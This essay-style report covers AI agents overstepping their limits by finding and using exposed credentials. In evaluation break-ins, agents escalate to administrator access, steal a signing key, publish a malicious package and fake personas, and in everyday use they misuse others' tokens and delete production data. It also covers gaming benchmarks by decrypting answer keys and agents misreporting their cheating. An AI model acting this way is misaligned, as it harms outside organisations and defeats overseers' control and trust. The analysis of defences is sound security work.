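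From there, agents used one credential to get another. They ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and collected keys for its code repositories, private network and internal messaging. They downloaded four private repositories and a 731-megabyte private file of CyberGym material. In less than 13 hours, they went from running commands on one server to having administrator access on several groups of servers. One agent hid a private archive on Hugging Face by encrypting it and uploading it in five parts to a public dataset.

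Hugging Face announced on July 16 that somebody had attacked it. OpenAI, a customer, wrote the next day to ask whether the attack had affected its data. On July 20, after an alert about its own systems, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the files its agents had stored in the Organization 1 account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials.

### A key in the cache

The alert that led OpenAI to this discovery came from a different set of agents, which had found something the earlier ones left behind.

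On July 13, agents had used another zero-day to steal the package service's signing key. The service uses this key to mark credentials as genuine, so anyone who has it can create an administrator credential that the service will accept. Key material from the earlier activity remained in a part of the service's cache that anyone could read without logging in.

On July 19, agents running a different OpenAI model found the encrypted key there, along with the means to decrypt it and the code for producing credentials. They made themselves administrators of the package service and then gained control of a cluster of servers in OpenAI's cloud. Agents also read 956 secrets from the company's credential store that day, including some for its security monitoring tool. That tool raised an alert at 12:03. OpenAI began stopping the tests at 17:37, three minutes after an agent had solved its assigned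 exercise.

The theft on July 13 required a new and fairly sophisticated exploit. Six days later, agents only had to find and read what the theft had left behind. Marlow Freight might remember writing `deploy_old.sh`, but OpenAI didn't yet know that its agents had stolen a key, so it had no reason to look for one.

### A password, a namesake and a debugging page

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the search, which began on July 23 and covered 141,006 test runs. By the next day, the company had found three incidents, involving six runs, in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems.

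The search had missed some runs with internet access. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, and widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, picked out 9.2 million. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. The rate of seven bad runs in 481 million is a poor guide to what agents do once they have internet access, because at least 98 percent of the transcripts showed no sign of it.

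All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises built by the security testing company Irregular. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but it did because of a configuration mistake. The instructions also didn't list which systems were in scope. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

In **the January incident**, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target by changing the target's network address to one that belonged to another machine. The model couldn't abandon the task, and while looking for another way to continue, it got into an outside organisation's machine. A password in a file there gave it administrator access. It then collected more credentials, changed settings to make the machine easier to enter, and read one person's personal information. It stopped only when its token budget ran out. Anthropic discovered the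 run in August, about seven months later, and then told the owner.

**Claude Opus 4.7** had to find the name of a user of a fictional company's chat application. In four runs, it mistook a real company with a similar name for its target. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model counted 433 users, downloaded their email addresses, read chat histories and deleted an account. It also found accounts with names like "ctf@example.com", which Anthropic suspects other AI agents had left.

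An OpenAI model made a similar mistake. OpenAI (2026) reports that, in another of Irregular's exercises, the fictional target's name matched a real web domain. The model exploited a basic weakness in the real website, then found and used credentials for running it.

Neither site was hidden, since a company wants people to find its website by name. At most, these companies were obscure because they were unlikely targets, and a coincidence of names was enough to change that.

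In the exercise, Claude Mythos 5 read setup instructions that told a company's developers to install a Python package that didn't exist. It published a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it, all of them probably scanners that security companies use to check new packages. One scanner exposed its credentials to the package, and Mythos 5 used them to enter the live database of the company running the scanner. PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour.

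An internal research model's target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. The model then searched the surrounding network addresses for the flag, scanning roughly 9,000 targets in all, and concluded that the machines there belonged to other contestants. One was a real company's application, and its debugging page, which programmers use to see what a program is doing, displayed credentials. The model broke in using credentials it had found and a well-known attack on databases, then downloaded files and installed a program for controlling the machine remotely.

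This company had done nothing to attract attention. The agent seems to have found it because its machine had a nearby network address, and the debugging page then made the machine easy to enter. The agent eventually recognised that the company was real and stopped. That may have been luck, because when Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the agent backed off within ten actions only 5.5 percent of the time.

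On July 27, Anthropic tried to contact the organisations from the first three incidents. It could reach only two, and neither had noticed anything. This isn't very surprising, since a login with a valid password looks much like any other login.

Anthropic first blamed the incidents mainly on the faulty test setup, because Claude had repeatedly described the real internet as simulated. In September it withdrew that explanation as too generous. It showed other copies of Mythos 5 the results of the model's actions one at a time, and they judged 79 percent of the results to come from real systems, so the model had the means to tell where it was. During the run, it had clearly acknowledged that the systems were real about 1 percent of the time.

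### Leftovers in a UK test

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave its agents internet access so they could download tools, as a human attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to break into simulated networks between July 25 and 28. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations.

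Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run out of 35. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe it could succeed only by going out of scope, but agents also went out of scope in runs where they had everything they needed.

Most of what agents did outside their tests involved deception rather than searching. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

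During the incident, an agent posted public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same exercise and explaining how to reuse the accounts and files it had left there. Later agents found the messages and used the accounts and files. OpenAI adds that GPT-5.6 Sol used a GitHub token that another company's agent had left where anyone could read it. In both cases, as with the key in OpenAI's cache, agents gained access through something another agent had left behind.

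AISI noticed the unauthorised activity on July 28, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. That monitoring wasn't designed to watch the agents, and the activity had already been going on for up to three days. AISI stopped the tests within about an hour.

### Government websites

Anthropic disclosed a milder set of cases on October 9. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four groups. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to avoid limits on its web-fetching tool.

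Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local government agencies in the United States. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) gives the example of a homicide tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent to a local police department. The model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description in the area". Anthropic has since restricted some kinds of internet access during testing.

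Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the four break-ins and says that the ones it has identified had minimal effect. Some occurred during internal use rather than tests, so agents can evidently get around a restriction without having been told to attack anything, although Anthropic's employees are not typical customers.

### How much of this was obscurity?

The table below sorts the main steps in the break-ins and the UK test by what failed. A step counts as obscurity if the agent found something where its owner probably didn't expect anyone to look, and finding it was enough to use it. A step counts as weak or missing access control if the agent used a service that people were meant to find but that had a poor login or none. The two categories can overlap, because a page that is safe only because nobody knows about it also lacks access control.

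| Incident | Step | What failed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May | Used Hugging Face tokens exposed online | Obscurity |
| OpenAI, May to July | Exchanged messages using the package service's shared login | Weak access control |
| OpenAI, June | Became administrators of the package service | Zero-day |
| OpenAI, July | Got past the network controls to the internet | Zero-day |
| OpenAI, July | Took over a CyberGym application that had no login | Missing access control |
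| OpenAI, July | Took Organization 1 credentials from a public archive | Obscurity |
| OpenAI, July | Took 14 Hugging Face tokens from a public dataset | Obscurity |
| OpenAI, July | Made Hugging Face's servers reveal credentials and run commands | Zero-day |
| OpenAI, July | Used credentials from those servers to enter other internal systems | Weak access control |
| OpenAI, July | Stole the package service's signing key | Zero-day |
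| OpenAI, July | Recovered signing-key material from the open cache | Obscurity |
| Anthropic, all four | Reached the internet from tests meant to be isolated | Missing access control |
| Anthropic, Opus 4.6 | Found an administrator password in a file | Obscurity |
| Anthropic, Opus 4.7 | Broke into the company with a similar name | Weak access control |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package under an unclaimed name | None of these |
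| Anthropic, Mythos 5 | Used credentials that a scanner exposed to the package | Weak access control |
| Anthropic, research model | Read credentials on a debugging page | Obscurity |
| AISI, GPT-5.6 Sol | Used a GitHub token that another agent had left in public | Obscurity |
| AISI, Mythos 5 | Used fake identities to promote malicious code | None of these |

Obscurity failed in seven of the 19 steps, access control failed in six, and four steps depended on zero-days. Dividing the steps differently would change these totals, and a few of the labels are debatable. OpenAI calls the flaws in the package service "zero-days", but the flaws its agents discovered in Hugging Face's servers seem to fit the definition too. The GitHub token is a doubtful case of obscurity, because the agent may have left it for others to find.

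The seven failures of obscurity differed in importance. The signing key and the password in the file gave agents administrator rights directly, so hiding them was the last protection. The 14 Hugging Face tokens probably mattered less. If their owners had cancelled them, the agents might have registered an account, as Mythos 5 did on PyPI, and used it to publish the same dataset. Cancelling the tokens would have been worthwhile, but it might have delayed the attack by only a few hours.

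The obscurity steps all took very little skill. It took some of the most capable models in existence to find a zero-day in a commercial product, but much weaker agents can read a token in a public dataset, and often an ordinary scanning program can too. Hidden credentials are therefore a problem for many more organisations than are likely to face a zero-day, and they are also easier to fix. Hugging Face hosted the dataset that contained its own users' tokens, so it was in a good position to find and cancel them before an agent found them.

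These tests make the agents look more dangerous than they would be in ordinary use, because the models ran without the filters that normally block hacking and most had instructions to break into something. Anthropic found that the filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked Anthropic's three main incidents. OpenAI tested its automatic reviewer, a second model that checks risky actions, on some of the runs from the Hugging Face attack and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each.

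But these safeguards mainly limit what an agent does with a credential. They don't make the credential harder to find, and an attacker can choose a model without them. The incidents are therefore better evidence that agents can find badly hidden credentials than that a customer's agent will use them. The agent looking for a protein file is an exception, because it used a stranger's token without being given a hacking task, though it too was still in training.

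The public cases are also a biased sample. Companies searched their records for break-ins, so they found the hiding places that failed. Nobody has counted the tokens and passwords that the same agents missed. The research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into at least one company, but hiding didn't necessarily protect the rest, since many probably had nothing to find or had proper logins. To measure how often hiding works, researchers would have to know in advance what was hidden and where.

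## What have agents found in everyday work and in tests with hidden answers?

Most of the agents in those break-ins had instructions to hack something. Agents also come across secrets in ordinary office and programming work, without being asked to look for them.

### Secrets found at work

*A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, November 2026) reports that a coding assistant couldn't find its configuration file during a routine code review, so it read all the environment variables on the machine and leaked live passwords. Environment variables are named settings that an operating system passes to programs, so they are a sensible place to look for missing settings. Developers often keep passwords there too, to keep them out of the source code. The assistant later reported that it had leaked HR tokens and passwords for live systems after reading entire configuration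 files in ten sessions.

The article is tagged with the names of NordLayer, a security company, and its product AI Scout, so the story seems to come from NordLayer. *Businesses can now see how employees actually use AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes AI Scout as a tool that shows employers which AI tools, prompts and agents their staff use. A company selling such a tool benefits from alarming stories about agents.

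The assistant's confession is also weak evidence, because a model can write a fluent confession whether or not it is accurate. Anthropic now regrets relying on Claude's account of what it believed during the break-ins. A log of the assistant's commands would be much better evidence of what it read and where the passwords went.

An agent can read a secret without using it, and can use it without passing it on. If an agent reads a password and ignores it, it may do no damage, and probably nobody will notice. If it uses the password to change something, the owner may notice the change. If it leaks the password, strangers can use it long after the agent has finished.

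Reading still carries some risk, because the model usually runs on another company's servers. *Claude Code can consume, transmit and compromise your .env files* (2026) describes a developer who used Claude through Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. Programmers often keep passwords for local development in a file called `.env`. The developer had instructed Claude in `AGENTS.md` not to read this file, but Claude read it anyway, and the contents went to the provider's servers. An agent's software sends the whole conversation to the model at every turn, so it may send the same password dozens of times. A careful company would replace a password that has left the developer's machine, even without evidence that a criminal has it.

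An agent that used a credential did much more harm to **PocketOS**, which makes software that car-rental businesses use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. Its founder, Jer Crane, described in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* how Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database and backups in April 2026.

The agent was working in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for trying out changes, when it ran into a credential that didn't match. In a press report reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Crane says the agent tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. To do so, it found a token unrelated to its task that had "blanket authority" over Railway's programming interface. The deletion took one request and nine seconds. Railway later helped repair the damage.

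The AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* entry uses the word "reportedly", and the detailed account comes from Crane, who had good reason to be angry with the companies involved. Railway's help makes it hard to doubt that the agent deleted something important, but Crane's explanation of why is less certain.

Like the token in Marlow Freight's `deploy_old.sh`, this one was readable by the agent and allowed far more than the task needed.

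### Misplaced tokens at Anthropic

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and risks, describes similar cases from the months when the company's own employees were trying out versions of the model before its release. These cases are more credible because they make Anthropic's product look worse.

In one case, an employee asked the model to open a pull request on GitHub, which is a proposal to add changes to a project. The model wasn't logged in. It searched an internal system, found a misplaced access token that it knew belonged to another user, and used that token instead of asking the employee to log in.

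In another case, the model needed to search the company's internal knowledge base but had no tool for it. It was running on an employee's computer, where it found a token for Slack, the company's messaging service. It then used the employee's account to ask an automated helper a question in a public channel. Anthropic notes that the employee had deliberately given the model broad permissions on that computer, so it is debatable whether the token was hidden. But those permissions didn't obviously cover posting messages in the employee's name.

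In a third case, which involved no secret, the model used an internal tool in an unsupported way. To do this, it had to set a variable whose name included `DO_NOT_USE_FOR_SOMETHING_ELSE_OR_YOU_WILL_BE_FIRED`. This suggests that a warning label can achieve little, and a note at the top of Marlow's old script might be no more effective.

Later models searched more aggressively. The *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* describes earlier versions of that model looking for credentials in the data that an operating system keeps about running programs. In several cases, these versions reached resources that Anthropic had deliberately withheld. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions.

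| Case | What the agent read | What it did with it | Whether it passed the secret on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing configuration file | Variables and configuration files | No use reported | Yes, it leaked live passwords |
| `.env` file | Passwords for local development | No use reported | To the model's provider |
| PocketOS | A Railway token | Deleted a database and its backups | No leak reported |
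| Anthropic, GitHub | Another user's token | Acted on GitHub as that user | No leak reported |
| Anthropic, Slack | The employee's token | Posted a message as the employee | No leak reported |

Four of these five cases began when a file, a matching credential, a login or a search tool was missing or didn't work. This fits the experimental evidence that agents search more widely when they are blocked. A company also can't judge the risk by how sensitive the task is, because opening a pull request and reviewing code are among the most routine programming tasks.

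An agent doesn't always use a credential within its reach. Anthropic built graphical-interface tests where the intended task was impossible but an obvious, improper workaround was available, such as using credentials to get past a login page. Opus 4.6 was slightly less likely than its predecessor to use that kind of workaround, but more likely to find another without asking, such as making up an email the task required.

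### How agents create new hiding places

Agents also leave secrets in new places. Claude Code can ask for permission before it runs a command. If the user approves the command and tells it not to ask again, it saves the command in a file, including any password the command contains. A developer who publishes the whole project may then publish the password too. The Hacker News' *Claude Code's “Don't Ask Again” File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026) reports that the security company Apiiro found 2,539 credentials exposed this way in 1,994 public repositories on GitHub.

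If a Marlow developer approves a command that includes the cloud token, the token is then in two files, and deleting `deploy_old.sh` removes only one copy. The developer may not know that the other file exists.

The OECD's *AI Coding Assistants Drive Surge in Secret Leaks on GitHub* (2026) summarises a broader count by GitGuardian, another security company. GitGuardian found nearly 29 million secrets in public GitHub contributions in 2025, 34 percent more than the year before. Contributions written with AI tools leaked secrets at about twice the rate of those written by people alone.

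Unlike the individual stories, this is a rate, but it doesn't show that AI tools caused the difference. People who rely on them may be less experienced, or may build more projects that connect to outside services and so need more keys. The human developer also usually decides what to publish.

Agents that can publish may leak secrets more directly. Business Quarter's *AI agents disclose confidential corporate information* (2026) covers a test by Cyberhaven, a data security company that sells protection against such leaks. Five models worked on 100 simulated business tasks and disclosed confidential information in 87. The tasks involved publishing, and the agents were allowed to publish outside the company. The result therefore shows that agents are poor at deciding what to leave out of a document, which is a different problem from searching for secrets.

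An agent can leak information because it doesn't recognise that the information is sensitive, or because it misjudges who will read it. For example, an agent might know that a password is secret and still put it in a report because it assumes that only colleagues will see it. SG AISI and KR AISI (2026), the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea, treated these as separate risks when they tested agents on 12 routine tasks, such as preparing for a new employee's arrival.

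### An answer key with a public password

The makers of a test know what they hid and where, so they can count how often agents find it.

BrowseComp, a test published by OpenAI, has 1,266 questions that a model must answer by searching the web. The answers are online in encrypted form, because anyone running the test needs them to mark it. The decryption key is in the test's public source code.

In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 found both. It first searched honestly, using about 30 million text tokens, three times as many as in Marlow's whole repository, and then began to suspect that the question came from a test. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test* reports that the model worked through a list of known tests, ruling out one called GAIA after checking 122 of its questions, and that helper agents searched for BrowseComp and its encryption method. The model read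 the method and the key in the public code and wrote its own program to decrypt the answers.

But the model's web tool couldn't open the encrypted file because of the file's format. The model looked for another copy, found one on Hugging Face, and decrypted all 1,266 answers.

The encryption used XOR, which compares two strings of bits and writes a 1 wherever they differ and a 0 wherever they match. The letter A is 01000001 in a common code for text. XOR with the key 01101011 turns it into 00101010, and applying the same key again turns it back into A. Anyone who has the key can therefore decrypt the whole file about as fast as a computer can read it.

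Claude Shannon proved that XOR encryption is unbreakable if the key is as long as the message, random, secret, and never reused. Even Kerckhoffs's rule assumes a secret key. BrowseComp's key was not secret, so the number of possible keys made no difference. A searcher needed only to realise which test it was taking and look in the right place, so the protection relied on obscurity.

Encrypting the answers still kept them from appearing as readable text in search results. This works well against accidental discovery and against people who have little motivation to cheat.

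*Anthropic Says AI Cracked Encryption! The Key Was in the Lock*, a commentary on a security blog, calls Anthropic's account disinformation because using a published key isn't cracking anything. The commentary is right about the encryption, but the model still had to guess that there was an answer key, work out which one, and connect a method, a key and a file from different places. A scanner that looks for passwords in a known format could not have done this.

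Such cases were rare. Anthropic checked one set of results, in which a lead agent divided the work among helpers, and flagged 11 unintended solutions among the 1,266 questions, or 0.9 percent. This figure includes answers that had leaked onto the web in other ways, so the agents may have solved far fewer questions by decoding the key. In the results for a single agent, a better detection program flagged three solutions that an earlier version had missed.

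Anthropic then added the leaked pages to a list of blocked sites and ran the 11 questions again. The model answered eight of them correctly without the leaks, so its score fell only from 86.81 to 86.57 percent, too small a difference for anyone to have spotted the cheating from the score.

A list of known pages can block only the copies of the answers that somebody knows about. The model had already got around one obstacle by finding a second copy of the file, and the next reader of the answers may well publish another.

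### Fixes in the version history

Coding tests often contain their own answers. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test, gives agents real bugs from public software projects to repair. The projects' developers fixed these bugs long ago, so if the test's copy of a project includes its later version history, an agent can display the official fix with one or two ordinary commands.

Whether looking up an existing fix counts as cheating depends on what the test is meant to imitate, according to CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. CAISI uses the term "solution contamination" for cases in which an agent gets information it would not have in the real situation. SWE-bench Verified is one of its examples, because someone repairing a new bug would have no existing fix to look up.

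CAISI built an AI tool to search the transcripts of its past tests for cheating, and people checked each case before it was reported. In *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, CAISI describes how it is changing its tests as a result and urges other testers to actively look for cheating.

The simplest repair is to delete the later history before the agent starts. This makes the scores meaningful again, but it doesn't make the agents search any less. When Gui did this, nearly all the models still searched for the fixes. The repair works only for material that the tester controls. In a test that allows web access, like BrowseComp, the tester can't delete other people's copies.

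Marlow is in a better position than the makers of a public test because it can change its secret, while they have to write new questions if their answers leak.

### Gray Swan's cheating rates

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the security startup Gray Swan, measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. In results published in December 2026, the 20 models cheated in 0.8 to 62.8 percent of runs, averaged over 25 scenarios.

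| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) uses "cheating" broadly to include tampering with the program that marks the work, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent has to free up space in storage that several teams share. One agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

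That agent behaved badly without finding anything hidden. The test's scores are a reasonable guide to which models respect limits, but they don't measure how often agents find or use hidden credentials. A model could score poorly without touching anyone else's password, or score well despite reading every password it came across, as long as it then did the task properly.

The average also doesn't show how cheating varies between scenarios. A model that cheated in every run of one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4 percent, almost the same as Claude Fable 5.2. That model would be a serious problem only for companies whose work resembles that one scenario.

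Faisal reports that Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times and that the margins of error are wide. The range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2 to 7.8 percent, so chance could easily explain the order of the best few models, though not the gap between the best and worst. Gray Swan sells private tests to AI developers but says it pays for the public ones itself.

Gemini 3.8 Flash came last, yet it was one of three models that never edited the forbidden file in Zhang's repair tasks unless a message claimed that someone had allowed it. A model's cheating rate depends heavily on the situations tested, and Zhang's agents had one explicit rule to follow, while Gray Swan's scenarios covered many kinds of misconduct.

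### From cases to frequencies

None of the workplace stories shows how often such things happen. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intentions. That would be one case in about 230 tasks if those agents had carried out 10,000 tasks in total, or one in about 23 million if they had carried out a billion. The catalogue, which METR presents as a collection of cases, doesn't show which rate is closer.

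Larger collections have the same limitation. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security company Cyera, counts 137 incidents in which agents caused real damage and divides them by type. The counts for each type are uncertain, because the chart shows 69 deletions and the text gives 65. More importantly, people report only what they notice. PocketOS noticed because its database disappeared. If the agent had read the Railway token without using it, there would have been nothing to report, so agents probably read credentials far more often than these collections suggest.

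Companies that run agents can do better by checking a sample of everything the agents do. Anthropic had a model review about 10 percent of Opus 4.6's actions during the internal trial. The review found "occasional incidents" of the model aggressively acquiring tokens, but Anthropic doesn't say how many. If the sample was random, the reviewer had about a 10 percent chance of seeing an incident that involved only one suspicious action. For an incident with five, the chance of seeing at least one of them was about 41 percent.

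*Claude Mythos Preview System Card* puts clear cases of the model covering up its actions at less than one in a million Claude Code transcripts. That rate applies only to cover-ups. The model may have searched for credentials more often, since an agent can do that openly.

A high cheating rate in a test can also overstate how often a model would cheat in everyday work. Opus 4.6 cheated in half of its attempts at a set of coding tasks that Anthropic had deliberately made impossible. If one in 1,000 of a customer's tasks were impossible, and the model cheated on those at the same rate, it would cheat on one task in 2,000.

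Headlines about how many models cheat are even less informative, because a model that cheats in only 0.5 percent of runs has a better than 99 percent chance of cheating at least once in 1,000 runs. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models in a set of hacking tests by the UK's AI Security Institute cheated, and that most denied it when asked. The denials are more informative, because they are another reason not to rely on an agent's own account of what it did.

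Even a careful count depends on how well people or programs recognise the behaviour. METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025) includes 103 transcripts in which a model tried to get around a task's limits without being prompted to. METR presumed another 8,229 transcripts in the dataset harmless without having a person read them, and expects about 6 percent of those labels to be wrong. That would be roughly 490 transcripts, nearly five times the 103 known cases, although these would include other kinds of behaviour too.

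## Which barriers hold when the agent knows where everything is?

Saltzer and Schroeder's open design principle, that a system's design should not be secret, suggests a test for hidden files and addresses. Suppose Marlow Freight gives an agent a list of every file, address and account name in the company. The *known-location test* is whether the company's protections would still work. The list leaves out passwords and keys, but if the agent can open a listed file that contains a password, it has that password too.

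The test is fairly realistic. An agent with access to Marlow's repository can list the files with one command. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that AI models from four companies reached real systems during security tests last summer, most of them by basic means, including reusing exposed credentials.

All three of Marlow's hiding places fail. The agent opens `deploy_old.sh` and reads the cloud token, goes straight to `/heron-42/`, and downloads the annual report on Monday. While drawing up the list, Marlow's staff find a fourth, a folder called `misc` that holds a backup of the customer database.

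| Hiding place | Replacement | What an agent with the list can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud token in `deploy_old.sh` | Marlow cancels the token, and a separate service holds the new credential | Read a token that no longer works |
| Administration page at `/heron-42/` | A login, with a permission check at every request | Reach the login form |
| Annual report on the public server | The file stays in private storage until Thursday | Request the address and get an error |
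| Customer backup in `misc` | Encryption, with the key in a separate service | Copy a file it can't read |

### Why a list of files to ignore is not a barrier

Many developers would first try the simpler step of giving the agent a list of files it must not open. This works as long as the model follows the instruction. Some software also makes the agent's file-reading tool refuse the listed files. But an agent that can run commands can still print a listed file, or write a three-line program that opens it, because the operating system checks only whether the agent's account may read the file. The agent can also learn from the list where the sensitive files are, much as visitors to a website can from its `robots.txt`.

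*Permitted but Unauthorized* (Kanchi, 2026) separates technical permission (the system won't stop an action) from delegation (somebody assigned the work). Software enforces technical permission, while delegation usually depends on people following procedures. An ignore list falls under delegation.

Kanchi's experiments show that the actions listed for an agent can strongly affect what it does. Two agents shared a system for releasing software. Each was responsible for one release but always had a tool that could cancel the other's jobs. In 624 runs where the agent's menu of suggested actions didn't mention the other agent's jobs, no agent interfered with them. When the menu listed cancelling those jobs and the benefit of doing so, and the agents were competing, they interfered in 118 of 156 runs.

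This is good evidence that leaving something off a menu lowers the chance of an agent using it, but it doesn't set a limit on that chance. These runs were short, with a deadline in the twelfth round, and an earlier, smaller test in a different setting recorded one agent interfering in ten runs without any such menu entry. To turn its ignore list into a barrier, Marlow could run the agent under an account without permission to read the listed files, or leave them out of the agent's sandbox.

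### Checking every request

A login protects the administration page if the server checks on every request who is asking and whether that person may take this action on this customer's account. An agent that knows the page's address and every employee's user name still needs a credential.

The protection fails if any route skips the check or does it badly. OpenAI's internal package service did check its users, but an old part of it that renewed tokens had a flaw that gave agents administrator rights on June 26. OpenAI explains that an agent sent this part a genuine renewal token together with a forged access token that specified administrator rights. The forged token's signature was invalid, but the service returned a valid token with those rights. The agent could then use the valid token to pass the service's other checks, even if they worked perfectly.

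Even a perfect permission check may allow more than the user asked for. *Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior* (Li, 2026) gives the example of a researcher who belongs to projects A and B and asks an agent to find out why a computing job failed in project A. If a misleading line in a log leads the agent to read project B's files, the computer allows it because the researcher's account has access to them. The account's permissions contain no record of what the researcher asked for. Li reports no experiments, but the same thing would happen at Marlow if an agent worked under a developer's own account.

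### Giving the account less

Least privilege reduces this problem by limiting what the account can do. The Hugging Face break-in was a small natural test of it. An agent running GPT-5.6 Sol took over a server that processed datasets and obtained its temporary credential. Hugging Face managed such servers with Kubernetes, software that distributes programs across many machines and stores the secrets they need.

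The credential let the agent read information about that one machine and the program running on it. Kubernetes denied the agent's requests for wider listings and the stored secrets. Such requests go to standard, publicly documented addresses, so the agent knew where to send them.

Other credentials from the same break-in had broader rights. An agent running OpenAI's internal research model used a server's token to read a secret belonging to the tool that controls access to Hugging Face's clusters. With that secret, it listed about 54 Kubernetes destinations and could view the contents of one cluster with administrator-level access. The narrow credential limited the damage one agent could do after stealing it, but it couldn't protect Hugging Face from agents that found credentials with broader rights.

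### Credentials for one task

A credential can also be short-lived. When a Marlow developer asks an agent to correct a price, a deployment service could issue a token that works for 15 minutes and permits changes only to the price page. If a copy ends up in a log, it will no longer work for an agent that reads the log the next day. The token in `deploy_old.sh` has worked for about four years.

Short token lifetimes don't help if an attacker can obtain new tokens. On July 9, OpenAI's agents got the package service to issue them year-long tokens without logging in. Four days later, agents stole the service's signing key and could make new credentials themselves, so even 15-minute tokens would hardly have slowed them down.

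In *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, Hagverdiyev (2026) tested what happens when a model misbehaves with a broad or a narrow token. Five small open models worked on 128 invented tasks involving files, calendars, emails and payments. Each task included text with a planted instruction, such as one to delete a report that the user had asked the model to summarize.

A model may behave well in one run and badly in the next, so comparing separate runs would partly measure luck. Hagverdiyev therefore recorded the model's request once, reset the system, and submitted the identical request under four sets of permissions. One was a broad token with no limits on actions or files. The other three permitted only the actions and resources the task needed. Of those, one also required proof that the sender held a matching private key, so a stolen token wouldn't work alone, and another used a separate program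 to decide whether to allow the request.

| Model | Valid decisions | Requests outside the task | Carried out with the broad token | Carried out with any narrow version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 1,280 | 636 | 454 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,280 | 522 | 484 | 0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1,267 | 629 | 465 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 1,277 | 154 | 133 | 0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 1,270 | 113 | 113 | 0 |

The broad token allowed 1,649 harmful requests in total, and another 405 failed for other reasons. Hagverdiyev acknowledges that the zeros are what a correctly built check should produce, so they don't show how often such checks fail in real companies. But the requests were the same in every column, so the narrow permissions prevented the harm without making the models behave any better.

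The study used planted instructions rather than blocked tasks, and each model got only one more decision after a refusal. None of those decisions caused harm. An agent that spends ten hours looking for another route would be a much harder test. The models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, were also far smaller than the ones that broke into Hugging Face.

A permission for the right action can still let an agent repeat it too many times. In one of Hagverdiyev's trial runs, a model made the same legitimate payment twice. The token did not limit the number of payments. To prevent this, the payment system would have to track what the agent had already done.

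### Harm within the rules

Kanchi studied a related problem in a simulated security team. Two agents were each responsible for one incident, but each was technically able to change both. To resolve an incident, an agent needed a shared slot, which went to the incident with the highest severity. Both agents could finish on time if they respected the real priorities.

Without any enforcement, Claude Sonnet 4.5 interfered with the other agent's incident in 27 of 40 runs, DeepSeek V3.2 in 24 and GLM-5 in 3. Kanchi then tried two defences: a fixed rule that refused any action on an incident assigned to the other agent, and a second model that approved or rejected each action before it ran. Each reduced the interference to zero. The fixed rule was guaranteed to do so, because it refused exactly the actions that the experiment counted as interference.

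The effect on missed deadlines is more informative. Without enforcement, the other agent missed its deadline in 15 runs with Sonnet 4.5 and 14 with DeepSeek. With either defence, it missed its deadline in at most one run per model.

The one remaining kind of harm was that an agent could exaggerate the severity of its own incident and take the slot from the other agent. Neither defence prevented this, because the agent was changing only its own incident. Kanchi reports five such exaggerations in the 240 runs with a defence, and one of them caused the other agent to miss its deadline.

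At Marlow, a token that permits changes only to the price page would stop an agent from deleting the website, but not from entering the wrong price. Marlow would need another check for that, such as requiring a person to approve any price change of more than 20 percent.

### Keeping the credential away from the agent

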